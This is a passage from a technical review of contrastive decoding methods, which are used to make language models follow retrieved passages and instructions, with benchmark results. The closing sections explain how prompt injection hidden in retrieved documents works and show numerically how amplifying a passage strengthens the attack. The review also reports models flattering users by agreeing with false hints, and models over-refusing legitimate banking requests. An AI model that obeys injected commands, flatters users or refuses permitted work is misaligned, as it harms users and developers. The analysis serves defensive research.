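CAD adds 18% to the token count because its baseline path leaves out the passage, which is most of the prompt. The strict instruction tells the model to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model knows. Adding this instruction gave about two-thirds of AdaCAD's counterfactual gain with almost no extra computation. Combining it with CAD gave the largest counterfactual gain of any method except Accept-or-Repair, but also the largest ordinary loss. In that combination, CAD amplifies the passage and the strict instruction together at one strength, whereas *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) gives them separate strengths.

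COIECD's scores are almost identical to CAD's because the researchers used α = 2 for COIECD and α = 1 for CAD. At these settings, both methods' formulas give 2 log p_prompted − log p_baseline inside COIECD's band.

CAD turned 12.2% of correct answers on ordinary passages into errors. Drawing a second plain sample did so for 2.7%, so chance explains only a small part of CAD's errors. AdaCAD turned 3.9% into errors and No-Worse CAD 0.9%, but they also corrected fewer of the wrong answers on counterfactual passages. CAD corrected 22.0% of those answers, AdaCAD 9.4%, and No-Worse CAD 1.2%.

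Subtracting correct memories causes some of the damage. When an ordinary passage contained the answer, Lee and colleagues found that CAD lowered F1 by 7.4 points if the model gave that answer at least a 50% chance without the passage, and by 3.0 points if that chance was below 1%. But nearly three-quarters of the answers were in the below-1% group, so that group accounts for more than half of the total loss. The model had little memory to subtract in those cases, so the loss probably came from CAD favouring other words from the passage, as it did with "two".

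A weaker fixed strength would have avoided most of the loss. At α = 0.5, CAD gained 5.9 points on counterfactual passages and lost 0.1 on ordinary ones, a better overall result than AdaCAD achieved at any strength tested. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that AdaCAD beat CAD by 3.4 points even after they tuned CAD's strength for each dataset. How the tokens were chosen may explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, using a partly different set of four models, CAD at α = 0.5 lost 3.4 points on ordinary passages and AdaCAD lost 1.3. The strict instruction lost 0.1 on ordinary passages and gained slightly more than AdaCAD on counterfactual ones.

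### Accept-or-Repair

All the methods above adjust tokens before there is an answer to examine. Accept-or-Repair first lets the model answer normally, then checks the answer against the passage:

1. Draw a plain answer. If it appears in the passage word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, return it.
2. Otherwise, draw an answer without the passage, to find out what the model remembers.
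3. Draw a replacement with CAD, and return it if it appears in the passage.
4. If it doesn't, draw another by contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage, and apply the same check.
5. If neither replacement passes, return the first one that gives an answer different from the memorized one. If there is none, return the plain answer.

A rule called the memory veto also applies to replacements. On multiple-choice questions, it bars the memorized option if another option shares more of its words with the passage. On other questions, it stops the procedure from falling back on a memorized answer that the passage doesn't contain.

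In one NQ-Swap passage, Ireland seceded from the United Kingdom in 1971. Qwen3-8B answered from memory with 1922, a year that isn't in the passage, and CAD changed the answer to 1971. The basketball answer of 111 is in its passage, so the procedure keeps it without running CAD.

The reason this helps follows from splitting a method's average gain into two parts:

gain = (share of answers in the passage × average change to them) + (share not in the passage × average change to them)

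For CAD on ordinary passages, the two parts are −3.4 and +1.3 points, which add up to the loss of 2.1. On counterfactual passages, they are −0.2 and +8.0. Keeping every answer that appears in the passage removes the negative part and leaves the positive one. Lee and colleagues also tested CAD with the check alone, without the veto or a second replacement. CAD with the check scored 68.3 on counterfactual passages and 76.0 on ordinary ones.

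The full procedure made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages incorrect. In those four, the passage contained the answer only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian". More than four-fifths of ordinary answers passed the first check and needed no further processing. On one graphics processor, the procedure took 1.30 times as long as plain sampling, about the same as CAD.

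Contrast is only one source of the improvement. When the researchers drew replacements with the strict instruction and no contrast, the mean fell from 74.9 to 71.9, still above every competing method. Much of the gain on FaithEval came from the veto. Adding it to plain sampling raised accuracy from 63.6% to 74.5%, slightly above CAD alone, and the full procedure reached 80.4%. Without FaithEval, Accept-or-Repair's lead over the best competitor shrinks to 1.6 points.

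The gain of 2.3 points on ordinary passages probably comes mostly from wording. Answers score higher on F1 when they use the reference's exact words, and the check selects answers copied from the passage. When a language model judged whether answers meant the same as the reference, the gain on ordinary passages was 0.3 points. A second judge's figures imply a loss of about the same size. More of the gain on NQ-Swap remained, at 3.9 and 7.1 points. Accept-or-Repair seems to keep most of the benefit of contrast on counterfactual passages and do little or no harm on ordinary ones.

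### Why the check suits short answers

In these tests, the correct answer to a short question is usually a name, date or phrase from the passage, so an answer that doesn't appear there is probably wrong. On NQ-Swap, checking whether the answer appeared in the passage flagged 99.5% of answers that repeated the original fact. Asking the model whether the passage supported its answer caught only about 55%, as did a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A model that answers from memory instead of the passage may also rely on memory when checking its answer.

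The check is less reliable when an answer does appear in the passage, because a wrong answer can appear there too, and the passage itself may be false. In an example from Tao and Agrawal, the question is when the United States normalized relations with China. The passage mentions a major announcement in 1978, and the model gives that year instead of January 1, 1979. Accept-or-Repair would keep the error. Also, if the model correctly replied that the passage doesn't contain the answer, Accept-or-Repair would reject that reply and look for a replacement in the passage.

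One-sentence answers need a looser rule than shorter ones, so Lee and colleagues ignored function words and words from the question, and required every other word to appear in the passage. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.3% on NQ-Swap and from 88.6% to 89.3% on ordinary passages. But this test can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a false claim that rearranges the passage's words. The researchers say long answers and answers that combine information from several places would need a different check.

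A text-matching check doesn't work for general instructions, because an answer can follow an instruction without repeating any of it. A reply in French obeys "Always reply in French" even if it shares no words with that sentence. The developer may also have forbidden repeating part of the prompt. In Mu and colleagues' guessing game, "submarine" would pass the check even though it is the one answer that breaks the rule.

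The broader procedure could still work where a program can check the output, such as for length limits and required formats. Most written principles would need a model to judge the output, and the self-checks on NQ-Swap missed nearly half of the memorized answers.

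## Amplifying the directive and the passage separately

CAD's baseline path changes two parts of the prompt at once. It leaves out the passage, and it rewords the directive, the sentence that tells the model what to do with the passage, because "Answer the question using the passage" makes no sense without one. CAD's gains could therefore come from amplifying the evidence, the instruction to use it, or both. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) separated the two. Lee and Park also worked on Accept-or-Repair, and the two studies use the same six models and share many of their runs.

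### Replacing one part at a time

The prompts have four parts: the directive, an instruction to give only the answer in a few words, the passage that serves as evidence, and the question. A matched baseline replaces one part and keeps the other three. The researchers isolated the directive by reversing it to "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage." They isolated the passage by replacing it with the one from another test question.

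Both kinds of baseline have been used before. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) contrasted the relevant passage with an irrelevant one. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) compared the model's internal states under pairs of prompts that had the same passage and question and differed only in whether the model should follow the passage or its prior knowledge.

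### How much each part changes the predictions

Lee, Park and Lim had each model answer 200 NQ-Swap questions with the full prompt. They then calculated how much less likely the words of the model's answer became when they replaced one part of the prompt. They did this with both the counterfactual passages and the original ones. The table gives the median drop per token over the six models, in nats. A drop of one nat divides a probability by e, or about 2.7.

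| Part replaced | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 0.37 | 0.15 | 59% |
| Passage | 7.24 | 4.97 | 31% |

On counterfactual passages, reversing the directive lowered a typical token's probability by about a third, while replacing the passage lowered it by a factor of about 1,400. With both kinds of passage combined, the passage's effect was 22 times the directive's in the median model, so CAD mostly amplifies the passage.

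The directive's effect fell by a larger share than the passage's in all six models. The reversed directive is an instruction to give the answer the model remembers. The two directives therefore require different replies only when the passage contradicts that answer. The passage affects the reply even when the model already knows the fact, because the model takes its wording from the passage. Amplifying the directive should therefore change ordinary answers less than counterfactual ones.

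The two effects also overlap. Replacing both parts lowered the log-probability by only 0.77 times the sum of the drops from replacing each part alone. An instruction to ignore the passage has little effect once the passage is irrelevant.

### Why a small average effect can matter

These averages cover every token of an answer, including predictable ones such as the second half of a name already determined by its first half. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in a model's written reasoning are nearly certain, and that a minority of "forking tokens" determine the direction of the text. A directive that has almost no effect on most tokens can still determine the answer by changing a forking token.

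Suppose an answer has five tokens and the directive's effect averages 0.37 nats per token, for a total of 1.85 nats. If the whole effect falls on the first token, and the first token of the passage's answer has a 20% chance under the original directive, that token would have about a 3% chance under the reversed directive. Contrast at α = 1 would raise the 20% to 66%.

Lee, Park and Lim also measured the effect on the model's choice of answer by comparing the probabilities of the passage's answer and the original answer to each NQ-Swap question. Reversing the directive divided the odds of the passage's answer by between 4 and about 4,400 (1.4 to 8.4 nats), depending on the model. Replacing the passage still had a larger effect, but the median ratio between the two effects was 7.3 instead of 22. Llama 3.1 8B depended most on the directive. With the full prompt, it favoured the passage's answer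 by a median of 6.2 nats, and reversing the directive reduced this by a median of 5.8.

A shift can also be too small to change the answer unless the contrast is strong. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, the prompt falsely states that Spain's official language is Arabic and tells the model to follow the context. This raised the logit for "Arabic" from 17.4 to 18.1, but "Spanish" stayed at 19.4. Contrast with the original prediction would put "Arabic" ahead only above α = 1.8, while the threshold was 0.08 in their example about France.

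### Instructive Decoding

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of contrasting an instruction with a distorted version of itself in *Instructive Decoding*. They tried four baselines: the instruction with words deleted and shuffled, no instruction, a random word, and an "opposite" instruction telling the model to respond with the opposite of what it is asked. They subtracted 0.3 times the baseline logits from the logits for the original instruction and took the highest-scoring token, which is equivalent to α = 0.43.

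The main test had 119 tasks that the models had not seen in training, such as rewriting questions and writing titles. The score, Rouge-L, measures how much a model's output overlaps with a reference answer. All the models except Alpaca-7B had trained on other tasks from the same collection.

| Model | Ordinary generation | No instruction in baseline | Opposite instruction in baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
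| Tk-Instruct 770M | 41.1 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Tk-Instruct 3B | 45.4 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| OpenSNI-7B | 48.1 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | 23.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

Subtracting a baseline helped most when the baseline was one that hurt the model's performance most if followed directly. But the opposite instruction beat an empty baseline by less than half a point in every row, so most of the gain came from amplifying the real instruction. On a different collection of tasks, using the opposite instruction as the baseline raised the 770M model's score by only 0.2 points, while the empty baseline raised it by 1.3.

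Some tasks also had large losses that the averages don't show. With the opposite instruction, OpenSNI-7B's score rose from 54.4 to 62.3 on judging whether a question can be answered, but fell from 43.3 to 34.6 on word analogies. Gains were smaller when the prompt included two worked examples, probably because the examples already made the task clear.

In the 2026 tests, Lee, Park and Lim applied the method to the directive alone, with its reversed version as the baseline and α = 2. This raised the average score by 5.8 points on counterfactual passages and left it unchanged on ordinary ones. Using another question's passage as the baseline, at the same strength, raised the score about as much on counterfactual passages but lowered it by 4.2 points on ordinary ones, as expected from the measurements.

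### Two baselines with separate strengths

Factorized contrastive decoding (FCD) uses both matched baselines:

guided logits = z_full + α_D (z_full − z_D) + α_P (z_full − z_P)

z_D comes from the prompt with the reversed directive, and z_P from the prompt with another question's passage. The researchers chose α_D = 1.0 and α_P = 0.5 on separate questions and used them for every model. (The paper calls these strengths γ, but its γ is the contrast strength α, not 1 + α.) An earlier image-editing paper, *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), similarly uses one guidance strength for the original picture and another for the editing instruction.

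In the earlier example of a right answer with one rival, CAD at α = 1 lowered the right answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.38, because the model gave it 0.9 without the passage. Suppose the model also gives it 0.9 with an unrelated passage, and 0.72 with the directive reversed. FCD then gives the right answer 0.52, narrowly ahead of its rival. The passage contrast still pushes towards the rival, but at half the strength, and the directive contrast adds little. If reversing the directive also raised the right answer to 0.9, FCD would lower it to 0.24, below CAD's 0.38. FCD therefore depends on the directive having little effect when the passage and the model's memory agree.

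In the main test, FCD gained 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it turned 3.7% of correct answers into errors, compared with 7.1% for CAD, and corrected 17.9% of wrong answers, compared with 15.0% for CAD. On counterfactual passages, CAD corrected more wrong answers than FCD (26.0% against 22.1%) but also turned more correct answers into errors (3.1% against 1.8%). For the same CAD runs on ordinary passages, Lee and colleagues reported a higher share of correct answers turned into errors, 12.2%, apparently because they required an exact match. Here a short written answer counts as correct if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

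The results differ widely between models. The table shows the change in score, in points, compared with plain sampling.

| Model | Counterfactual, directive only | Counterfactual, FCD | Ordinary, directive only | Ordinary, FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.1 | +1.7 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +6.4 | +6.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +7.0 | +7.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.6 | +6.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
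| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.1 | +10.9 | −4.3 | −1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +8.8 | +10.6 | +6.1 | +7.0 |

The average gain on ordinary passages comes mainly from Mistral, which tends to answer in full sentences. FCD cut its answers from 10.4 tokens to 7.5, and F1 tends to be higher for shorter answers. Without Mistral, FCD loses an average of 0.4 points on ordinary passages, the directive alone loses 1.3, and CAD loses 2.6. FCD still does much less damage than CAD, but the evidence that it improves ordinary answers is weak. The gain on counterfactual passages depends less on Mistral and is still 6.5 points without it. Qwen3-32B, a larger model tested with the same settings, gained 8.1 points on counterfactual passages and lost 2.2 on ordinary ones.

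Variants of the method show where its advantage over CAD comes from. The score here is the mean of the counterfactual and ordinary averages.

| Method | Strengths | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 1 | 70.3 |
| One baseline with the directive reversed and the passage replaced | 1 | 70.7 |
| Two baselines, equal strengths | 1 and 1 | 71.1 |
| Two baselines, separate strengths (FCD) | 1 and 0.5 | 71.5 |

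Each change adds about 0.4 points, so the separate strengths account for only about a third of the advantage. A variant with two different unrelated passages as baselines scored 70.4, which suggests the second baseline helps because it isolates the directive.

Some of the counterfactual gain has little to do with overriding memory. The researchers counted a question as known if the model could usually answer it without the passage. FCD gained 10.3 points on known questions, as expected, but also 6.7 points on the others, where the model had no correct memory to override. On those questions, contrast may have helped the model find the answer in the passage or state it more briefly.

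A clearer directive also helped. The strict instruction from the Accept-or-Repair comparison raised plain sampling's score on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 60.3, and FCD's contrast raised it further to 66.8.

FCD scored lower than Accept-or-Repair on both kinds of passage. Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler version that keeps any answer found in the passage and uses directive contrast to replace the rest. Its mean score was 71.5, the same as FCD's. So for short answers taken from a passage, checking whether the answer appears there worked as well as adding a second baseline.

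### Saying that the answer is missing

Another test used passages that don't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" in that case, and the baseline with the reversed directive leaves this rule out. FCD raised the share of correct "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. All six models improved, by between 2.9 points (Mistral) and 11.7 points (Llama).

This test is closer to a developer's rule than the earlier ones, because the right reply depends on the instruction and can't be copied from the passage. But the models still made up an answer half the time. Every passage in the test also lacked the answer, so the test can't show whether FCD made the models say "unknown" too often.

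The passage contrast may have limited the gain. Its baseline keeps the "unknown" rule but uses an unrelated passage, which gives the model even more reason to reply "unknown". Subtracting that baseline would make "unknown" less likely.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, found this problem in models that answer questions about images. The prompt let the model decline when it couldn't tell, and the baseline paired the same instruction with a distorted image. In about three quarters of the cases where both declining and answering passed the plausibility mask, the instruction pushed the model towards declining more strongly with the distorted image than with the real one. Contrasting the two then turned justified refusals into wrong answers. Removing the instruction from the baseline caused the opposite error, and one model, LLaVA-Mistral, declined to answer about three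 quarters of all questions.

Their solution calculates the image contrast without the instruction:

guided logits = z_real, with instruction + α (z_real − z_distorted), both without instruction

The instruction keeps its ordinary effect, and α strengthens only the evidence from the image. With the same instruction and a distorted image as the baseline, this method beat contrast with the instruction in both paths on four of five models in a food-recognition test, but by at most 2.5 points. It lost by 1.4 points on the fifth. The score counted both correct answers and justified refusals. This method can't help when the model ignores the instruction, because it never amplifies the instruction.

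### New endings for famous quotations

MemoTrap tests an instruction without a passage, such as one that calls for ending "Better late than" with "early" instead of "never". It was one of 11 winners in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Inverse Scaling* and attribute the pattern to larger models relying more on memorized text and less on the prompt. People who checked a sample of the 936 items agreed with every answer.

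Lee, Park and Lim compared three baselines on 631 items, choosing the strength for each on separate items.

| Baseline | Strength | Requested ending given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | – | 66.0 |
| Instruction removed | 0.5 | 69.1 |
| Requested word replaced with another item's | 2 | 72.0 |
| Requested word replaced with the memorized ending | 1 | 72.7 |

Contrasting the prompt with one that differs only in the requested word gained about twice as much as contrasting it with one that has no instruction. A chat model that receives only "Better late than" may complete the saying, explain it or ask what the user wants, so removing the instruction amplifies every effect of being asked for a quotation. When both prompts ask for a quotation and differ in one word, most of those effects cancel out, and the remaining difference reflects which word the user requested. Using the memorized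 ending in the contrasting prompt was not significantly better than using another item's word, so the method can be used without knowing what the model has memorized.

Removing the instruction worked far better on older models. When Shi and colleagues did this in 2023, LLaMA-13B's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 57.1%. That model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had much more room to improve. Even with the best baseline, the newer models missed more than a quarter of the endings, on a task that people find easy.

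### What carries over to other instructions

The MemoTrap result is the best evidence here that matched baselines help with instructions in general. It supports the approach of Mu and colleagues, who deleted only the rules from a system prompt and kept the rest. But the result covers only instructions that name the exact word the model should produce. A rule such as "be concise" or "protect the user's privacy" has no single word to replace, and its opposite may change the tone and content of the answer as well.

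The directive's small effect on ordinary passages is also unlikely to carry over to other instructions. The effect is small because the directive and its opposite lead to the same answer when the passage agrees with the model's memory. Most instructions have no such overlap. For example, "Reply in French" and "Reply in English" lead to different answers to every question. A rule that limits an assistant to banking should make no difference to a banking question, but Dong and colleagues found that contrasting the prompt with a default one made models refuse many legitimate requests.

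A developer could check for this before using contrast by measuring a rule's effect on requests it should change and on those it shouldn't. The check only has to score answers the model has already written. Using a separate strength for every rule would take much more compute, because each matched baseline requires its own run of the model. A system prompt with ten rules would require eleven runs per token, compared with three for FCD.

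## False and hostile text in the prompt

A higher score on counterfactual passages means that a model more often gives the false answers those passages support. Benchmarks such as FaithEval count this as success because a passage that contradicts the model's memory stands in for news the model hasn't learned, such as Argentina's third World Cup win. But the score would rise in the same way if the passage were a forgery. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, CAD raised the share of FaithEval questions on which six models chose the false answer supported by the passage from 63.6% to 73.7%.

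In an example from Lee and colleagues, who report the same runs, the question is whether a rock, a crystal, a mineral or a bone would most likely form a fossil. According to the passage, recent studies show that minerals play a pivotal role. Qwen3-14B correctly chose the bone with plain sampling and with CAD. When Accept-or-Repair barred "a bone" as the memorized answer, the model switched to "a mineral", which the benchmark marks as correct. Accept-or-Repair had the highest FaithEval score in that comparison, which means the model gave the most false answers when using it.

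Both studies warn about this risk. *Two Views, Two Strengths* advises users to check any passages retrieved from sources they don't control before using its method. Lee and colleagues note that an answer can be false even if a passage supports it.

### When memory is right and the passage is wrong

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, built a benchmark that rewards models for rejecting false passages. It has three cases:

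- **Correction:** the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right.
- **Resistance:** the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong.
- **Agreement:** both are right.

The same question can belong to different cases for different models, so the researchers first tested what each model knew. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and wrote three versions of a question about each. Each model answered every version without a passage, once by always taking the most likely token and several times by random sampling. The researchers counted a version as known if the first answer was right and enough of the samples agreed, and as unknown if the first answer was wrong and few samples were right. They included a fact in the benchmark only if all three versions were known or all three were unknown.

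The researchers then paired each fact with a true passage or a false one, such as one that calls John Adams the first US president. Each case had 400 questions. This table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four models without instruction tuning: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 13B.

| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
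| Passage at half its usual effect (α = −0.5) | 32.8 | 28.2 | 87.1 |
| Ordinary generation | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| CAD, α = 0.25 | 74.5 | 1.4 | 72.7 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| CoCoA | 48.4 | 0.8 | 44.6 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

The models almost always followed false passages, even without contrast. When a passage named Lyon as the capital of France, all four answered "Lyon" under ordinary generation. CAD therefore had little room to lower scores further in the resistance case, and the largest drop in any model was five points.

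Exact matching also makes that drop hard to interpret. CAD lowered scores far more in the other two cases, where the passage was true, partly because it changed the form of the answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, often gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage, which exact matching counts as an error. Some of the answers counted as failures to resist the false passage may also have been correct but followed by extra text. FaithEval is better evidence that CAD makes models answer from false text more often, because its multiple-choice answers don't have this problem.

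The table also helps explain CoCoA's puzzling results in earlier tests. According to Jiang and colleagues, CoCoA's released code fixes the weight λ at 0.5 and adds a contrast term that isn't in the CoCoA paper's formula. Together, these make the code equivalent to CAD at α = 0.5.

Contrast does the most harm when the model would otherwise have answered correctly despite a false passage. If the passage has made the correct answer less likely but still the model's top choice, amplifying the passage's effect can make the false answer more likely than the correct one, as it did for the rival in the earlier example. The same calculation produces the right answer when a true passage has only partly overcome a wrong memory. The formula uses only the two predictions, so it can't distinguish these cases.

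### Choosing between memory and the passage

Jiang and colleagues propose Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which adjusts the passage's effect at each token. If the model is more confident with the passage than without it, as measured by the probability of its top token, ARR amplifies the passage's effect. Otherwise, ARR reduces that effect, which moves the prediction back towards the model's memory. The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in AdaCAD, so α ranges from −1 to 1.

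ARR raised resistance in every model, to between 15.8% and 33.3%. Correction fell by two to four points in three of the four models, although the abstract says ARR didn't sacrifice it. Average correction rose only because Llama 3 8B improved from 59.5% to 75.0%.

In the other three models, ARR raised resistance by an average of 15.8 points and lowered correction by 3.1. At those rates, it increases correct answers overall if prompts contain at least one false passage on a question the model would otherwise get right for every five true passages on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The chat version of Llama 2 13B did worse, gaining 10.5 points on resistance and losing 17.8 on correction. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each gained about 24 points on resistance and lost about five on correction.

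The researchers conclude that the direction of the change matters more than its size, but their test on Qwen2.5-7B only weakly supports this. With the size fixed at 0.5, ARR averaged 1.1 points above ordinary generation over the three cases, compared with 4.4 points when the divergence set the size.

A more serious weakness is that ARR uses confidence as a sign of truth. Suppose a model assigns "Washington" a 90% probability from memory, but assigns "Adams" 95% after reading a forged passage. ARR would then amplify the forged passage's effect. A passage that states a falsehood plainly is likely to raise the model's confidence in this way, which may be why ARR still failed on at least two-thirds of the resistance questions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not account for the source's reliability.

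### Unhelpful documents

Search systems also return documents that are true but don't answer the question. In *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave models the top Wikipedia passage that a search tool found for each question, then scored questions with helpful and unhelpful passages separately. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in percent. PopQA includes many questions about obscure facts, and entropy weighting is the researchers' own method.

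| Dataset | Helpful, ordinary | Helpful, CAD | Helpful, entropy weighting | Unhelpful, ordinary | Unhelpful, CAD | Unhelpful, entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.9 | 72.5 | 89.2 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 43.8 |
| NQ | 63.1 | 58.4 | 62.0 | 14.4 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| PopQA | 83.0 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 13.6 |

CAD lowered accuracy in every comparison, even when the passages were helpful. Over all TriviaQA questions, the model scored 61.7% with no passage, 61.3% with the retrieved passage, and 49.7% with the retrieved passage and CAD.

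Entropy weighting starts from the prediction without the passage and adds part of the passage's effect:

guided logits = z_without + w (z_with − z_without), where w = H_without / (H_without + H_with)

H is the entropy of each prediction. The weight w is two-thirds if the passage halves the entropy and one-third if the passage doubles it. The contrast strength is α = w − 1, which is never above zero, so the method never amplifies a passage. It improves on ordinary generation by reducing the influence of passages that leave the model's predictions uncertain.

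Entropy weighting gives little protection against a convincing falsehood, which makes the model more certain and so gets a high weight. On NQ-Swap, the model followed the altered passages about as often with entropy weighting as with ordinary generation. Kim and colleagues count this as a success because the method didn't treat conflicting passages as irrelevant.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of changing how models use passages, across 11 models. The seven methods included entropy weighting and COIECD but not plain CAD. When a passage was relevant, a model succeeded if it gave the passage's answer, even if the researchers had swapped in a false one. When a passage was irrelevant, a model succeeded if it gave the answer it would have given without the passage, even if that answer was wrong.

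No method did well with both relevant and irrelevant passages. Entropy weighting helped with irrelevant passages but did worse with conflicting ones. On Natural Questions and on a fact-checking dataset with real web evidence, each method's gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Several methods scored almost perfectly on simple, one-sentence conflicts but not on the more realistic data, which is a reason for caution about results from artificial conflicts in general.

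Asking the model directly whether a passage was relevant worked better than entropy weighting for ignoring irrelevant passages. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B with separate checks for relevance and faithfulness kept its original answer in 73.3% of irrelevant cases, compared with 57.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B with entropy weighting. But the smaller model followed relevant passages less often, in 59.1% of cases compared with 65.9%.

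### When retrieved documents disagree

CAD has a different problem when the prompt contains both true and false documents. Its baseline leaves out all of them, so CAD amplifies their combined effect. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests this with 568 invented company facts, which no model could have memorized. Each question comes with one correct document and others that are false, out of date or irrelevant.

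CAD made almost no difference. With five documents, Qwen3.5-9B answered 17.8% of questions correctly both with and without it. With ten documents, accuracy was 10.6% without CAD and 10.2% with it. The small models in this test had trouble choosing between documents, and amplifying the effect of the whole set did not help them choose.

The paper's own method compares documents with each other. It first prompts the model to judge whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. At every token, it scores each document by adding the probability of "yes" to a measure of how confidently the model predicts the next token from that document. It then adds the difference between the predictions from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring documents to the prediction from the full set. Accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B rose to 21.5% with five documents and 13.0% with ten.

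Most of the improvement came from the question about sufficient information. Without it, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B scored 10.4% with five documents, compared with 11.4% for ordinary generation, and with ten documents the two were about level. Confidence alone is a poor guide because a misleading document can also make the model confident in its next token. But a false document can appear to answer the user's question just as well as a true one. The false documents in this test also contained hints of doubt, such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard". A deliberate forger would leave these out, so the method's gains may be smaller against forged documents.

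### Prompts that invite flattering errors

Models also often agree with false claims that users put in a prompt. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a review was positive or negative and added a wrong hint, such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive" for a negative review. The wrong hints lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on film reviews from 93.3% to 36.0%.

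In their method, a language model first rewrites the user's question in neutral terms. The neutral question goes on the prompted path, and the original question, with its misleading text, goes on the baseline path, which contrast subtracts. With α = 1 and a plausibility mask, this restored Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 91.8%. The method was less effective when the question contained invented details about the review, raising accuracy on film reviews from 44.2% to 61.8%.

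Most of the benefit may come from rewriting the question neutrally. On restaurant and business reviews with invented details, Llama 2 7B scored 57.1% with the misleading question, 75.6% with the neutral question alone and 76.7% with contrast, so the rewrite accounts for about 94% of the total gain. With Llama 3 70B, a more robust model, contrast lowered accuracy on film reviews with invented details from 87.3% to 85.6%.

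The hints in this test were always wrong, so the test doesn't measure what happens when the user is right. Suppose a review is positive, and a model assigns "positive" a probability of 80% when asked neutrally and 95% when the user correctly hints at that answer. Subtracting the hint's effect at α = 1 lowers the probability to 46%, so the model answers incorrectly. The method is therefore safe only if someone already knows that the hint is misleading.

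### Where a hostile instruction sits

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or another document that a model reads. This is called prompt injection, and how often it works depends on where the text appears. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% in retrieved text.

Position also determines what contrast does to an attack. Suppose a system prompt tells a model only to summarize documents, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to do something else. At the deciding token, let the margin be the logit for obeying the developer minus the logit for obeying the attacker. A positive margin means the developer wins. The invented margin has four parts:

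- **Base:** −1, the margin with neither the system prompt nor the attack.
- **System prompt:** +3.
- **Attack:** −1.5.
- **Interaction:** −1, the further loss when the system prompt and the attack appear together, for example because the attack tells the model to disregard earlier instructions.

These add up to −0.5, so the attack narrowly succeeds under ordinary generation. Contrast changes the margin according to the usual rule:

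guided margin = margin + α (margin − baseline margin)

If the baseline leaves out only the system prompt, its margin is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. The difference is +2, and at α = 1 the guided margin is +1.5, so the developer wins. If the baseline leaves out only the document, its margin is −1 + 3 = +2. The difference is −2.5 and the guided margin is −3, so the attack, which barely succeeded without guidance, now succeeds easily.

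The next table adds a baseline that leaves out both and a stronger attack whose interaction with the system prompt is −4. All guided margins use α = 1.

| Left out of the baseline | Margin, interaction −1 | Margin, interaction −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary generation) | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| System prompt | +1.5 | −4.5 |
| Document with the attack | −3.0 | −9.0 |
| Both | 0.0 | −6.0 |

Amplifying the system prompt helps only if the prompt still favours the response the developer wants when the attack is present. With an interaction of −1, the prompt's remaining effect is 3 − 1 = +2. With an interaction of −4, it is 3 − 4 = −1, so the prompt now favours the wrong response, and amplifying it lowers the margin from −3.5 to −4.5.

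This can happen when the system prompt contains something the attacker wants, such as the secret word in Mu and colleagues' guessing game. Deleting only the rules from the baseline avoids this problem, as long as the rules still give some protection.

In this calculation, amplifying the document makes any successful attack worse, because the attack has already shifted the margin towards the attacker. CAD amplifies the supplied passage, so a developer who adds it to make answers follow retrieved evidence would also strengthen any commands hidden in that evidence. Guidance that replaces the developer's system prompt with a default one keeps the document in both paths, so it doesn't amplify the document directly.

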